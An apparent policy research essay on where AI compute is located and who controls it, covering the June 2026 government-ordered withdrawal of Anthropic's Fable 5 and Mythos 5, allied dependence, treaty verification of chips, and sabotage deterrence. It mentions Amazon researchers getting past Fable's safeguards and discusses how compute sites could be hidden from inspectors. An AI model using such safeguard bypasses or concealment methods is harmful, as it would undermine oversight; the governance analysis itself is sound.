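National programs duplicate one another's work, and pooling solves this only if members accept that most of them will not host the main site. The EU's gigafactories show how hard that is. Their 600,000 chips, at almost four H100-equivalents each, would total about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than xAI was aiming for at Colossus 2 this year. But the EU expects to spread the chips over at least seven member states, so a large site would have only about 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is reasonable for serving researchers and companies across Europe but poor for training the largest models.

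Poorer countries that build compute at home may rely on dirty electricity and scarce water. Syed and colleagues modeled a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in several countries. The cluster would emit about 14,300 tons of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh and 13,800 in India, but about 2,000 in Kenya, which has much cleaner power, and only 412 in Sweden. In the UAE, which is rich but extremely short of water, cooling the cluster by evaporation would use 34 million liters a year, as much as 940 people use. Immersing the chips in liquid would cut that by 98%.

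These estimates are for hypothetical clusters and use national averages, so they are better for comparing countries than for judging a particular site. Water use is modest at this scale, but a site with 100,000 chips would use about a hundred times as much, enough for roughly 92,000 people, which would be significant in a dry region.

Syed and colleagues recommend that poorer countries use small models instead of training frontier ones. These countries could also share compute. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists pooled regional capacity as one way for a country to keep control of critical data and work without owning all the equipment. An East African facility on Kenya's grid would produce about a seventh of the emissions of the same cluster in Bangladesh. Kenya's neighbors would not have to build their own power plants for it, but they would depend on Kenya's government and would need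 guarantees of access that it could not easily withdraw.

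## Whether hosting gives control, and how allies can lose access

A government that hosts a data center has legal authority over the site, but it may not be able to make the machines do anything. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw the leading AI model from every country within hours, regardless of where the chips running it were located.

### What each party can do

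- The host government can tax, inspect or seize the site and attach conditions to its permits and power connection, but its police cannot make engineers abroad keep the software running.
- The owner can switch customers off, reroute their work to another country and withhold software updates. It can do most of this remotely and without notice.
- The supplier's government can refuse licenses for new chips, spare parts and software. Chips that are already running generally keep running.

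The supplier's power could grow if chips came with built-in controls, such as a counter that halts the processor after a licensed amount of work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware and finds that enforcement inside the chip is among the least mature. By one estimate that Ansari cites, chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and widespread use would take another 4 years. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and they would offer little protection against an owner determined to tamper with them.

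The owner also knows more than the host about what the chips are doing. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, for billing. A host government that only has power meter readings can see that something large is running, but cannot tell an AI training run from a climate simulation. To enforce conditions on how the chips are used, it needs the operator's records.

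### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins start from the idea that states with AI chips on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI. Their census covers the places where large cloud companies rent out GPUs, the chips most used for AI. They sort countries into "Compute North", which hosts chips suited to developing advanced models, "Compute South", which hosts chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert", which hosts no public cloud AI chips. On this view, a Compute South government might regulate how companies use AI within its borders, but it would have little say over how they train it. The census leaves out chips that companies keep for themselves, such as xAI's at Colossus.

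Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) object in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that such maps are based only on territory. International law also lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China have laws that can force their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. If an American company runs a data center in Brazil, both Brazil and the United States therefore have a legal claim there.

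To see how far such claims might reach, the researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, worth $360 billion. They first put a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, then ran ordinary searches and checked every entry by hand. The sample runs to the third quarter of 2024 and includes planned sites, supercomputers and clouds as well as ordinary data centers.

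The researchers coded ownership as public, private or a public-private partnership. They also recorded the nationality of every company and government involved, and whether each was an operator, funder, owner or hardware supplier. Operators were companies that ran the site or provided cloud services there. The researchers started from a list of well-known operators and checked that each had played that role, so supplying only chips or money did not count. Few projects had published their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

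| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but these include most of the expensive ones and account for about 75% of investment with a known operator. The suppliers are even more concentrated. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs, although the sample is limited.

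Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start with one market research firm's estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, then add 48% of the remainder. The 54% covers large data centers of all kinds, but AI compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI puts 72% of AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, the total is about 82%. If they also run three quarters of the sites without an identified operator, the total is closer to 86%.

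These figures measure legal claims. The researchers note that a claim leads to control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates, and they expect Washington to have to negotiate with host countries. The listed operators also differ widely in how much control they have. Amazon can close a cloud customer's account remotely, while Equinix mainly rents out space and power for its customers' own machines.

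Even with those reservations, the survey weakens the case for onshoring as a way to bring the world's AI compute under American law, because American companies abroad already extend that law well beyond the chips on American soil. Onshoring's added benefit is that no second government has a claim on the same machines.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration now reviews the most advanced American models before release, under a framework it has not published. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters especially to allies, because they lost access to a model overnight in June.

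On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

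At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division said that night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

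Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, attackers could do everything in that report despite the cutoff, though Mythos is far more capable at hacking. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again. Anthropic says it also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and that it promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

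Commerce had acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a license. Lawfare explains that BIS can send such letters without public notice and had previously used them to block chip sales to China. This letter was broader than any before it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter barred every foreign person in the world.

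Lawyers also doubt that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model's weights or source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but that is laborious, and the export rules do not treat possible access to a technology as a release of it. Still, a good legal argument gives an ally little protection against a cutoff that starts the same evening. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the withdrawal came a week later, so the lawsuit played little part in restoring access.

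### What allies lost and how they responded

The EU lost Mythos days after Anthropic offered it access. The offer came in early June after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban also covered foreign organizations that were using the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In Britain, MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026).

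Few of them lost AI altogether, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. The EU still had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. The loss was most serious for defenders, who needed the strongest model before attackers got an equivalent.

The European Commission's first response was mild. A spokesperson said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Politicians were blunter. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

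When the G7 leaders met in France the following week, they were considering a scheme to give a limited number of trusted partners access, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The leaders' closing statement promised closer cooperation on AI, but the group has no formal powers (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

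The White House said it was weighing innovation against security concerns that affected allies too. No government visibly retaliated, and the EU joined Pax Silica before the end of the month. This may be partly because allies had little to threaten with. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht said that no other country was close enough in data centers or chip production to make the administration reconsider. Euronews (2026) reported that European governments also disagreed about how much to spend on reducing their dependence.

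Washington reserved the right to act again in its letter lifting the controls, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that strategic partners should help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Partners have not had that role so far. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and released it broadly only after officials agreed, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under the unpublished framework, the government reviews new models for 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify for early access.

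Two later reports suggest that allies are losing access. According to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, American officials reportedly must now approve the lists of partners who can use the most capable cybersecurity models. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a Financial Times story that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test that model before its September release, although comparable American organizations did. Anthropic has not publicly explained why.

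Approved lists also make it easier to cut off allies. In June, Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so its American customers lost access to the models too and had reason to complain. With a list, the government can exclude foreign organizations without cutting off American ones, as it did with Mythos between June 26 and June 30.

### Three ways to depend on the United States

The June order cut off access to a model but left customers' rented chips running. Commerce has not ordered a general cutoff of compute to an ally, and the remote access rule of November 2026 targets companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes. The analysis below is therefore partly inference, and it assumes that Washington wants to cut off an ally and that American companies obey.

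**An ally rents compute in the United States.** Suppose a British university trains its own model on 5,000 H100s in Virginia. Commerce sends the cloud company a letter, and the company closes the account. The training run stops, and the university loses access to its data and the partly trained model. Judging by what happened in June, this would take hours. The university would keep anything it had copied to Britain, but would need other chips to use it. The five largest American owners hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a replacement of the same size might well come from another company to which Commerce could send the same kind of letter. The British government could not enter the data center or give orders to its staff, because both are in the United States.

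**An ally hosts American-owned compute.** Suppose the university's chips are in an American company's data center in Sweden, a country friendly to Britain but subject to its own pressures. The company can close the university's account just as quickly, and it can do the same to a Swedish customer of that site. Users can also lose access to any American model that runs there, since Anthropic's June cutoff covered every region.

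The difference is that Sweden can order the company's local subsidiary to restore service, though the company would break American law if it obeyed and Swedish law if it refused. Sweden could then seize the site, but its engineers would have to get into locked machines and replace the owner's control software, and the owner might have erased data or encryption keys first. No ally has tried this with a large AI data center. Restoring service within weeks seems optimistic for a government that has not prepared, though local staff who already know the systems would shorten the delay.

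The threat of seizure may be more useful than seizure itself. At Soliman's figure of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, Europe's roughly 2 gigawatts of AI compute would cost $60 billion to $100 billion to build. American companies own enough of it that they would lobby hard in Washington against a cutoff that put it at risk.

**An ally owns American-made chips.** A public data center in Germany runs on Nvidia chips that belong to the state. The US Commerce Department can tell Nvidia to stop shipping, which blocks the next delivery and any spare parts that need a license. The data center keeps running its own models and open-weight ones. It loses access to closed American models like Fable as fast as everyone else does, because their developers set the terms of access.

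A data center that cannot replace its chips loses its share of the world's compute more through growth elsewhere than through chip failures. Suppose 5% of the German chips fail each year and none can be replaced. After two years, the data center still has about 90% of them. But if the world's compute keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, the data center's share falls to less than a fifth of what it was. A block on software updates would make things worse, especially when new models need newer software or someone finds a security flaw in the old version.

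| Ally's position | What a cutoff stops | How soon | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents compute in the United States | All work there, and access to data | Hours | Copies kept at home |
| Hosts American-owned compute | Customers' accounts and American models | Hours | Chips it could seize, but perhaps not run for weeks or months |
| Owns American-made chips | New chips, some parts and updates, closed American models | Models in hours, chips from the next delivery | A working cluster and open-weight models |

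### What hosting is worth without ownership

Skeptics of hosting can point to June, when customers in Frankfurt lost Fable on the same evening as customers in Ohio and no European government could do anything about it. Hosting gives a state little protection in a crisis if it cannot operate the machines without their owner's cooperation. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple data center capacity within five to seven years, but Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard. Europe could therefore host far more compute and still be about as easy to cut off.

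The best reply is that a country without any compute has even less control. A country that rents compute abroad cannot inspect, tax or seize the machines, and its engineers have none to practice on. Hosts can also strengthen their position in advance by requiring, as a condition of the permit, local staff who can run the site alone, encryption keys held in the country, and a share of the chips set aside for public use with an open-weight model already installed. Some companies would refuse and build elsewhere. Without such terms, though, a host would probably not have gotten into the machines before a cutoff as short as June's ended.

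## How location changes international agreements on AI

Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI development would need to check compliance, and compute is the part of AI they could check most easily. A developer can copy code and data in seconds, but training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply. According to Ansari, compute is useful for this purpose because inspectors can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and both can measure how much there is. The location of the chips made no difference in the June cutoff, but it matters more for an agreement because inspectors need the host government's permission to enter the building.

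### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements from 2024 and 2025. It divides the work into three tasks: watching the sites that governments have declared, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding hidden chips.

Ansari rates inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records as usable today for watching declared sites. Software that analyzes power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the work. Inspectors could soon also confirm a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers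 would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A treaty between rivals would need stronger evidence, and the tools for providing it are much less mature. One is proof of training, in which the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training and inspectors rerun a few segments to check that the results match. Another is a secure area inside the chip that certifies what the chip has run, which so far works for single chips but not for clusters of thousands. Ansari expects these tools to take about as long to develop as off switches built into chips, and warns that sometime between about 2032 and 2036, chip production may spread to so many places that nobody could require the tools in every new chip.

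Ansari wants the tools to meet the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear sites, where inspectors rely on detecting cheating because they have no power to stop it. The tools could therefore be breakable. A government laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical, and inspectors could find traces of the work. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be a greater danger, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

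*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence of what the compute did without the need to trust the chips. If no method satisfies the other side, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator cut the power and inspectors confirm that it stays off. This requires no new technology, but the host must let the inspectors in.

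Tracking new chips depends much less on where the data centers are. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data center in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Onshoring would therefore do little to make tracking easier.

### How large a site someone could hide

Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify data centers drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Cooling equipment usually reveals a site. A data center of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have even one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket.

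How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The times below assume that each H100 runs continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real training runs would take several times longer.

| H100s at the site | Power | What an observer might notice | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | Large cooling plant and power supply | 3 hours | 4 months |
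| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 4 months | over 300 years |

Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations and one at 10²⁵. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets it at 10²⁴ and would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites are probably good enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷, because a site small enough to escape them would need years to exceed it, but they are not good enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁴. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so governments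 would have to lower any limit over time, and smaller hidden sites would become dangerous.

Developers could also train a model across several small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not include deliberately hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s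 draw about 130 megawatts, and the largest naval reactors already produce that much, so a state might power a hidden site without using its grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that underwater data centers would be hard to find with satellite images and inspections. But *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that frontier training needs.

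People may be the best source of information. The strict treaty proposal relies on whistleblowers and on interviews with researchers, equipment vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems. The host country matters most here, because a technician in Ohio can call a reporter or a member of Congress, while one in Inner Mongolia would run a much greater risk by doing so. The United States would probably find it harder to hide a large site than China would, so American negotiators have more reason to insist on inspections.

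Nobody knows how many AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million of the roughly 20 million sold may have no known owner. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China is similar, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, so much of the uncertainty probably concerns China.

### Few signatures and few checks

The United States and China host about 82% of the world's AI compute. Including the sites that American companies run elsewhere, about 92% falls under the two governments' laws. An agreement between them could therefore cover nearly all frontier compute, at least in principle. Each additional host country adds a government that could refuse inspectors, which is an argument for keeping compute in a few countries.

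The eight proposals to slow frontier AI treat compute abroad differently depending on whether the host country has joined. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and seven include on-site inspectors, so a site in a member country would face much the same checks as one at home. Three include export controls on AI chips, which would stop countries outside the agreement from adding to their stock. Only the strictest would also keep those countries from renting computing time from members. Under the other seven, a developer in a non-member country could still train on rented chips unless the host's inspectors caught it. If the UAE did not sign, the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would fall outside such an agreement unless Washington required the American companies that will run part of it to comply abroad.

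Concentration also means that an agreement without the United States and China would cover little of the world's compute. The remaining countries would have about 18% of it, and only about 8% after subtracting the sites that American companies probably operate. They could inspect little beyond one another's sites and would have to rely on the United States and China to restrain themselves.

Some researchers worry that restraint would not be enough. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else and gains a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it impose its preferred outcomes on other states indefinitely. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that merely believed it was might attack first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from concentration,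 arguing that a clear lead for democracies relieves the pressure to cut corners on safety, although this helps only if the leaders use the extra time to be careful.

An agreement could itself concentrate power, because whoever could halt a forbidden training run could also halt a competitor's. Ansari warns that large AI companies might influence the regulators, and that governments might suppress academic research or abuse the system to control their citizens. One remedy would be to lock large training runs until several governments provided digital signatures, but nobody has built a prototype. These dangers would exist wherever the chips were, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Onshoring removes one possible check, a second government with authority over the machines, though this check is weak if that government cannot run them.

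Chinese scholars already describe American control of chips as a form of rule over other countries. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines the draft chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March and concludes that Washington was positioning itself as a "gatekeeper" of global AI infrastructure. Under the draft, American officials could have visited foreign data centers and read their operating logs, which the paper says would have turned those sites into American enclaves. The paper also says the largest projects would have required both investment and security guarantees, while Reuters reported that either would have been enough.

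An AI treaty would require the same kinds of inspections, so Beijing's complaint matters for negotiations. Beijing would presumably object less if the inspectors worked for an international body and also visited American sites, such as those in Tennessee. China's government has proposed institutions of its own, including a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Agreeing on the limit would be as hard as agreeing on inspections. Freezing each country's compute at its present share would leave China with about a seventh of the American total, while giving both countries the same cap would require only the United States to cut back. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that slowing everyone else down benefits China because it is behind, and that counting and capping works for weapons but not for a general-purpose technology. A limit on the size of training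 runs would also affect the United States first, so Washington would probably accept one only if it feared the technology, or its rivals' reaction, more than it valued its lead.

### What hosting adds to an ally's bargaining power

Allies would want something for joining an agreement, such as early access to new models or a share of the inspectors' jobs. How much they could get depends on each side's no-deal position, what it would have if the talks failed. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational bargainers should divide the benefits of a deal. When they can divide the total freely, each side gets its no-deal position plus half of the remaining gain. If the agreement is worth T and the no-deal positions are a and b, the first side gets:

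a + (T − a − b)/2

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agreement between the United States and an ally is worth 100 in total. Without it, the United States would have 60 and the ally 10, so the agreement adds 30. If they split that gain equally, the United States ends up with 75 and the ally with 25.

Now suppose that the ally hosts American-owned chips worth 10 to whichever side can use them, and that it could keep them running if the talks failed. The American no-deal position falls to 50 and the ally's rises to 20. Agreement still adds 30, but the United States now gets 65 and the ally 35. The ally gains 10 without seizing the chips, because the United States knows the ally could keep using them if the talks failed.

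The shift disappears if the owner can switch the chips off remotely. The ally would then gain nothing by seizing them, so it would do better leaving them running and collecting the taxes. The no-deal positions return to 60 and 10, and the split to 75 and 25. The ally could still cut the power, which would lower the United States' no-deal position by 10 without raising its own, and the split would be 70 to 30. The ally would lose the taxes and jobs by doing so, which makes the threat weaker than that split implies.

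| Illustrative case | No-deal position, United States | No-deal position, ally | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States | 60 | 10 | 75 to 25 |
| Ally hosts the chips and can run them | 50 | 20 | 65 to 35 |
| Ally hosts, owner can switch them off | 60 | 10 | 75 to 25 |
| Same, but the ally would cut the power | 50 | 10 | 70 to 30 |

An allied host's influence also weakens over time. A fixed stock of chips loses more than half its share of world compute in a year, so the host has to keep attracting new chips to maintain its influence.

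A country that concentrates compute at home gets better terms but also has less reason to sign. If the United States would get 85 without a deal and its ally 10, and a deal would give them 100 in total, agreement would add only 5. Inspections that reduced that total by 6 would make the deal worse than no deal. This is a drawback of onshoring for anyone who wants an agreement, whether with allies or with China.

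Nash's solution assumes that both sides know each other's position and bargain equally well. In the example above, the ally prefers any share over 10 to no deal, and the United States prefers any share over 60, so many splits would leave both better off. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) focused on tactics and argued that the advantage goes to the side that can visibly bind itself to a position. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 might make an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

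An ally could try the same thing with chips. Before the talks, its parliament could pass a law forbidding the government to accept less than 38 of the 100, and the United States would still do slightly better by accepting 62 than by walking away with 60. But the United States can bind itself too, because it negotiates with many hosts at once and can say that a concession to one would have to go to all of them. Schelling thought this argument favored the side with more negotiations under way. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands, they won't reach a deal.

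### Whether hosts could act like OPEC

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc hosting enough AI compute could have leverage like OPEC's over oil. They think even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would be enough if the hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline. AI services cannot be stored like oil, so customers would notice a cut immediately.

The comparison with oil exporters makes a host country's threat of brief disruption more plausible than a threat of lasting pressure. An oil exporter that cuts output may sell the oil later at a higher price, but a host that shuts down a data center never recovers the lost income. Oil-exporting states also own most of their wells, while American companies own many of the chips in other countries and could move important customers' work elsewhere.

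Growth would also reduce the effect of taking 5% of the world's compute offline. At the present growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, the world adds that much in about three weeks. The new chips already have buyers, so the loss would still delay a lot of work, but the delay across the whole market would be about three weeks of growth. Some customers would suffer much more, especially those that need a nearby site for speed or legal reasons.

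The possible members also have little in common. Reaching 18% would require every host except the United States and China to join, including Germany, Japan and the Gulf monarchies. The United States, with 72%, is the only country that could cut supply sharply on its own.

### Chips abroad as a pledge

A government can also make its promises more believable by putting chips within another country's reach. Economists call such a pledge a hostage, meaning something a party loses if it breaks its word. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguished between commitments, which two parties make to protect a relationship, and threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage, and observed that both usually involve specialized investments that are hard to reverse. A data center fits that description because the owner can ship out the chips but not the building or the power lines.

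Pledged assets deter cheating only if the expected loss is greater than the gain from cheating. Suppose that American companies owned all of Europe's AI compute, which would cost $60 billion to $100 billion to build, and that there was a 50% chance European governments would seize it if the United States broke an access agreement. The expected loss would be $30 billion to $50 billion, which might stop the US government from breaking the agreement over a trade dispute, but not if it thought the country's survival was at stake.

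A remote off switch weakens an ally's bargaining position more than it weakens the chips' value as collateral for a US promise. The ally may be unable to use the chips it seizes, but the owner still loses them, and a host that cannot profit from seizure is less tempted to invent an excuse for it. The larger weakness of this collateral is that the chips belong to companies, while the government makes the promises. If Washington broke its word, Microsoft or Amazon would bear the loss, and the president would feel it only through their lobbying.

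Investment matching between the UAE and the United States already comes close to an exchange of hostages. The UAE puts money into American data centers while American companies put chips in Abu Dhabi, so each government has jurisdiction over assets the other side values. Officials have presented the arrangement as investment, but it may also discourage either side from breaking the chip agreement.

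Pledges to a rival are much harder to make work. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could reassure China by putting assets in escrow, to be forfeited if it used powerful AI to threaten China's survival. They see two problems:

- If powerful AI made the United States far richer and stronger, it might no longer care about losing assets that look enormous today.
- The officials who made the promise might change their minds or leave office.

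Spending money in advance to show good faith would prove little, since a government that planned to break its promise would also spend it to avoid being attacked. US export controls keep the best American chips out of China, so any chips pledged to Beijing would have to be held in a third country that both governments trusted.

### Threats against data centers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could deter one another by threatening each other's AI projects, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival close to building AI far beyond human ability would sabotage the project, first through covert interference, then through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one trigger for sabotage, a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation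 without human researchers. They think the threat is feasible because frontier development needs data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. The threat therefore depends on the concentration that onshoring encourages.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still help, because a determined rival would have to spend resources protecting itself and might choose less dangerous methods. These are reasons to expect threats to delay a rival's project, but not to produce the stability they hope for.

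Rivals would also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Satellites and power meters cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption behind such proposals, that at some stage of progress outsiders could still detect a project and stop it in time. Abecassis thinks AI-run research might pass that stage within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could get far enough ahead to justify an attack, since their models are probably only months apart.

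Even if deterrence worked at first, it might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make very large data centers unnecessary, leaving rivals without clear targets. If projects became resistant to hacking and sabotage before then, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centers could lead to nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence would require security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside. That conflicts with a main purpose of onshoring, protecting the most advanced systems from everyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

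A strike on a data center in Tennessee would be an attack on American soil and would risk a nuclear response. An attacker might expect a milder reaction from the United States to a strike on an American-owned site in a smaller country. Training frontier models abroad could therefore make a strike more likely to happen but less likely to end in nuclear war. The host country would suffer the damage without having had any say in the project that provoked it, so an ally has good reason to ask what the owner intends to train at a site before it grants the permit.

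## Practical limits on concentrating and on dispersing compute

Companies prefer to build data centers where they can get electricity soonest. The United States has been one of those places, but waits for grid connections, equipment shortages and local opposition are making it harder to build there. Companies can train one model across several distant sites, so they don't need as much power in any one place. That could help the United States keep most new compute, or help its allies host more of it.

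### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues based their proposal for a coalition of democracies on a financial model. It estimates what the same data center would be worth over twelve years in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The data center draws 100 megawatts and runs Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The inputs are the cost of chips, buildings, cooling and power equipment; running costs; taxes; the opening date; and income from renting out the chips.

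The appendices to the Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper give the main assumptions. A large technology company pays for the site from its own cash. Each chip rents for about $10 an hour at first and less as newer chips appear, customers use 70% of the capacity, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The researchers add up twelve years of cash flow and a final value for the business, discounting both at about 6% a year. The total for the American site is roughly $10 billion.

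| Change to the American site | Loss in value over its life |
|---|---|
| Opens one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loses typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Opens three months late | about $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
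| Loses the immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting. Delaying a $10 billion stream of income by one year at a 6% discount rate reduces its present value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, which is about $570 million. A company racing to train a better model than its rivals would lose more than that, because this calculation leaves out the advantage of having the chips first. Electricity matters less than delay because it costs under 10% of what an American AI data center earns in a year.

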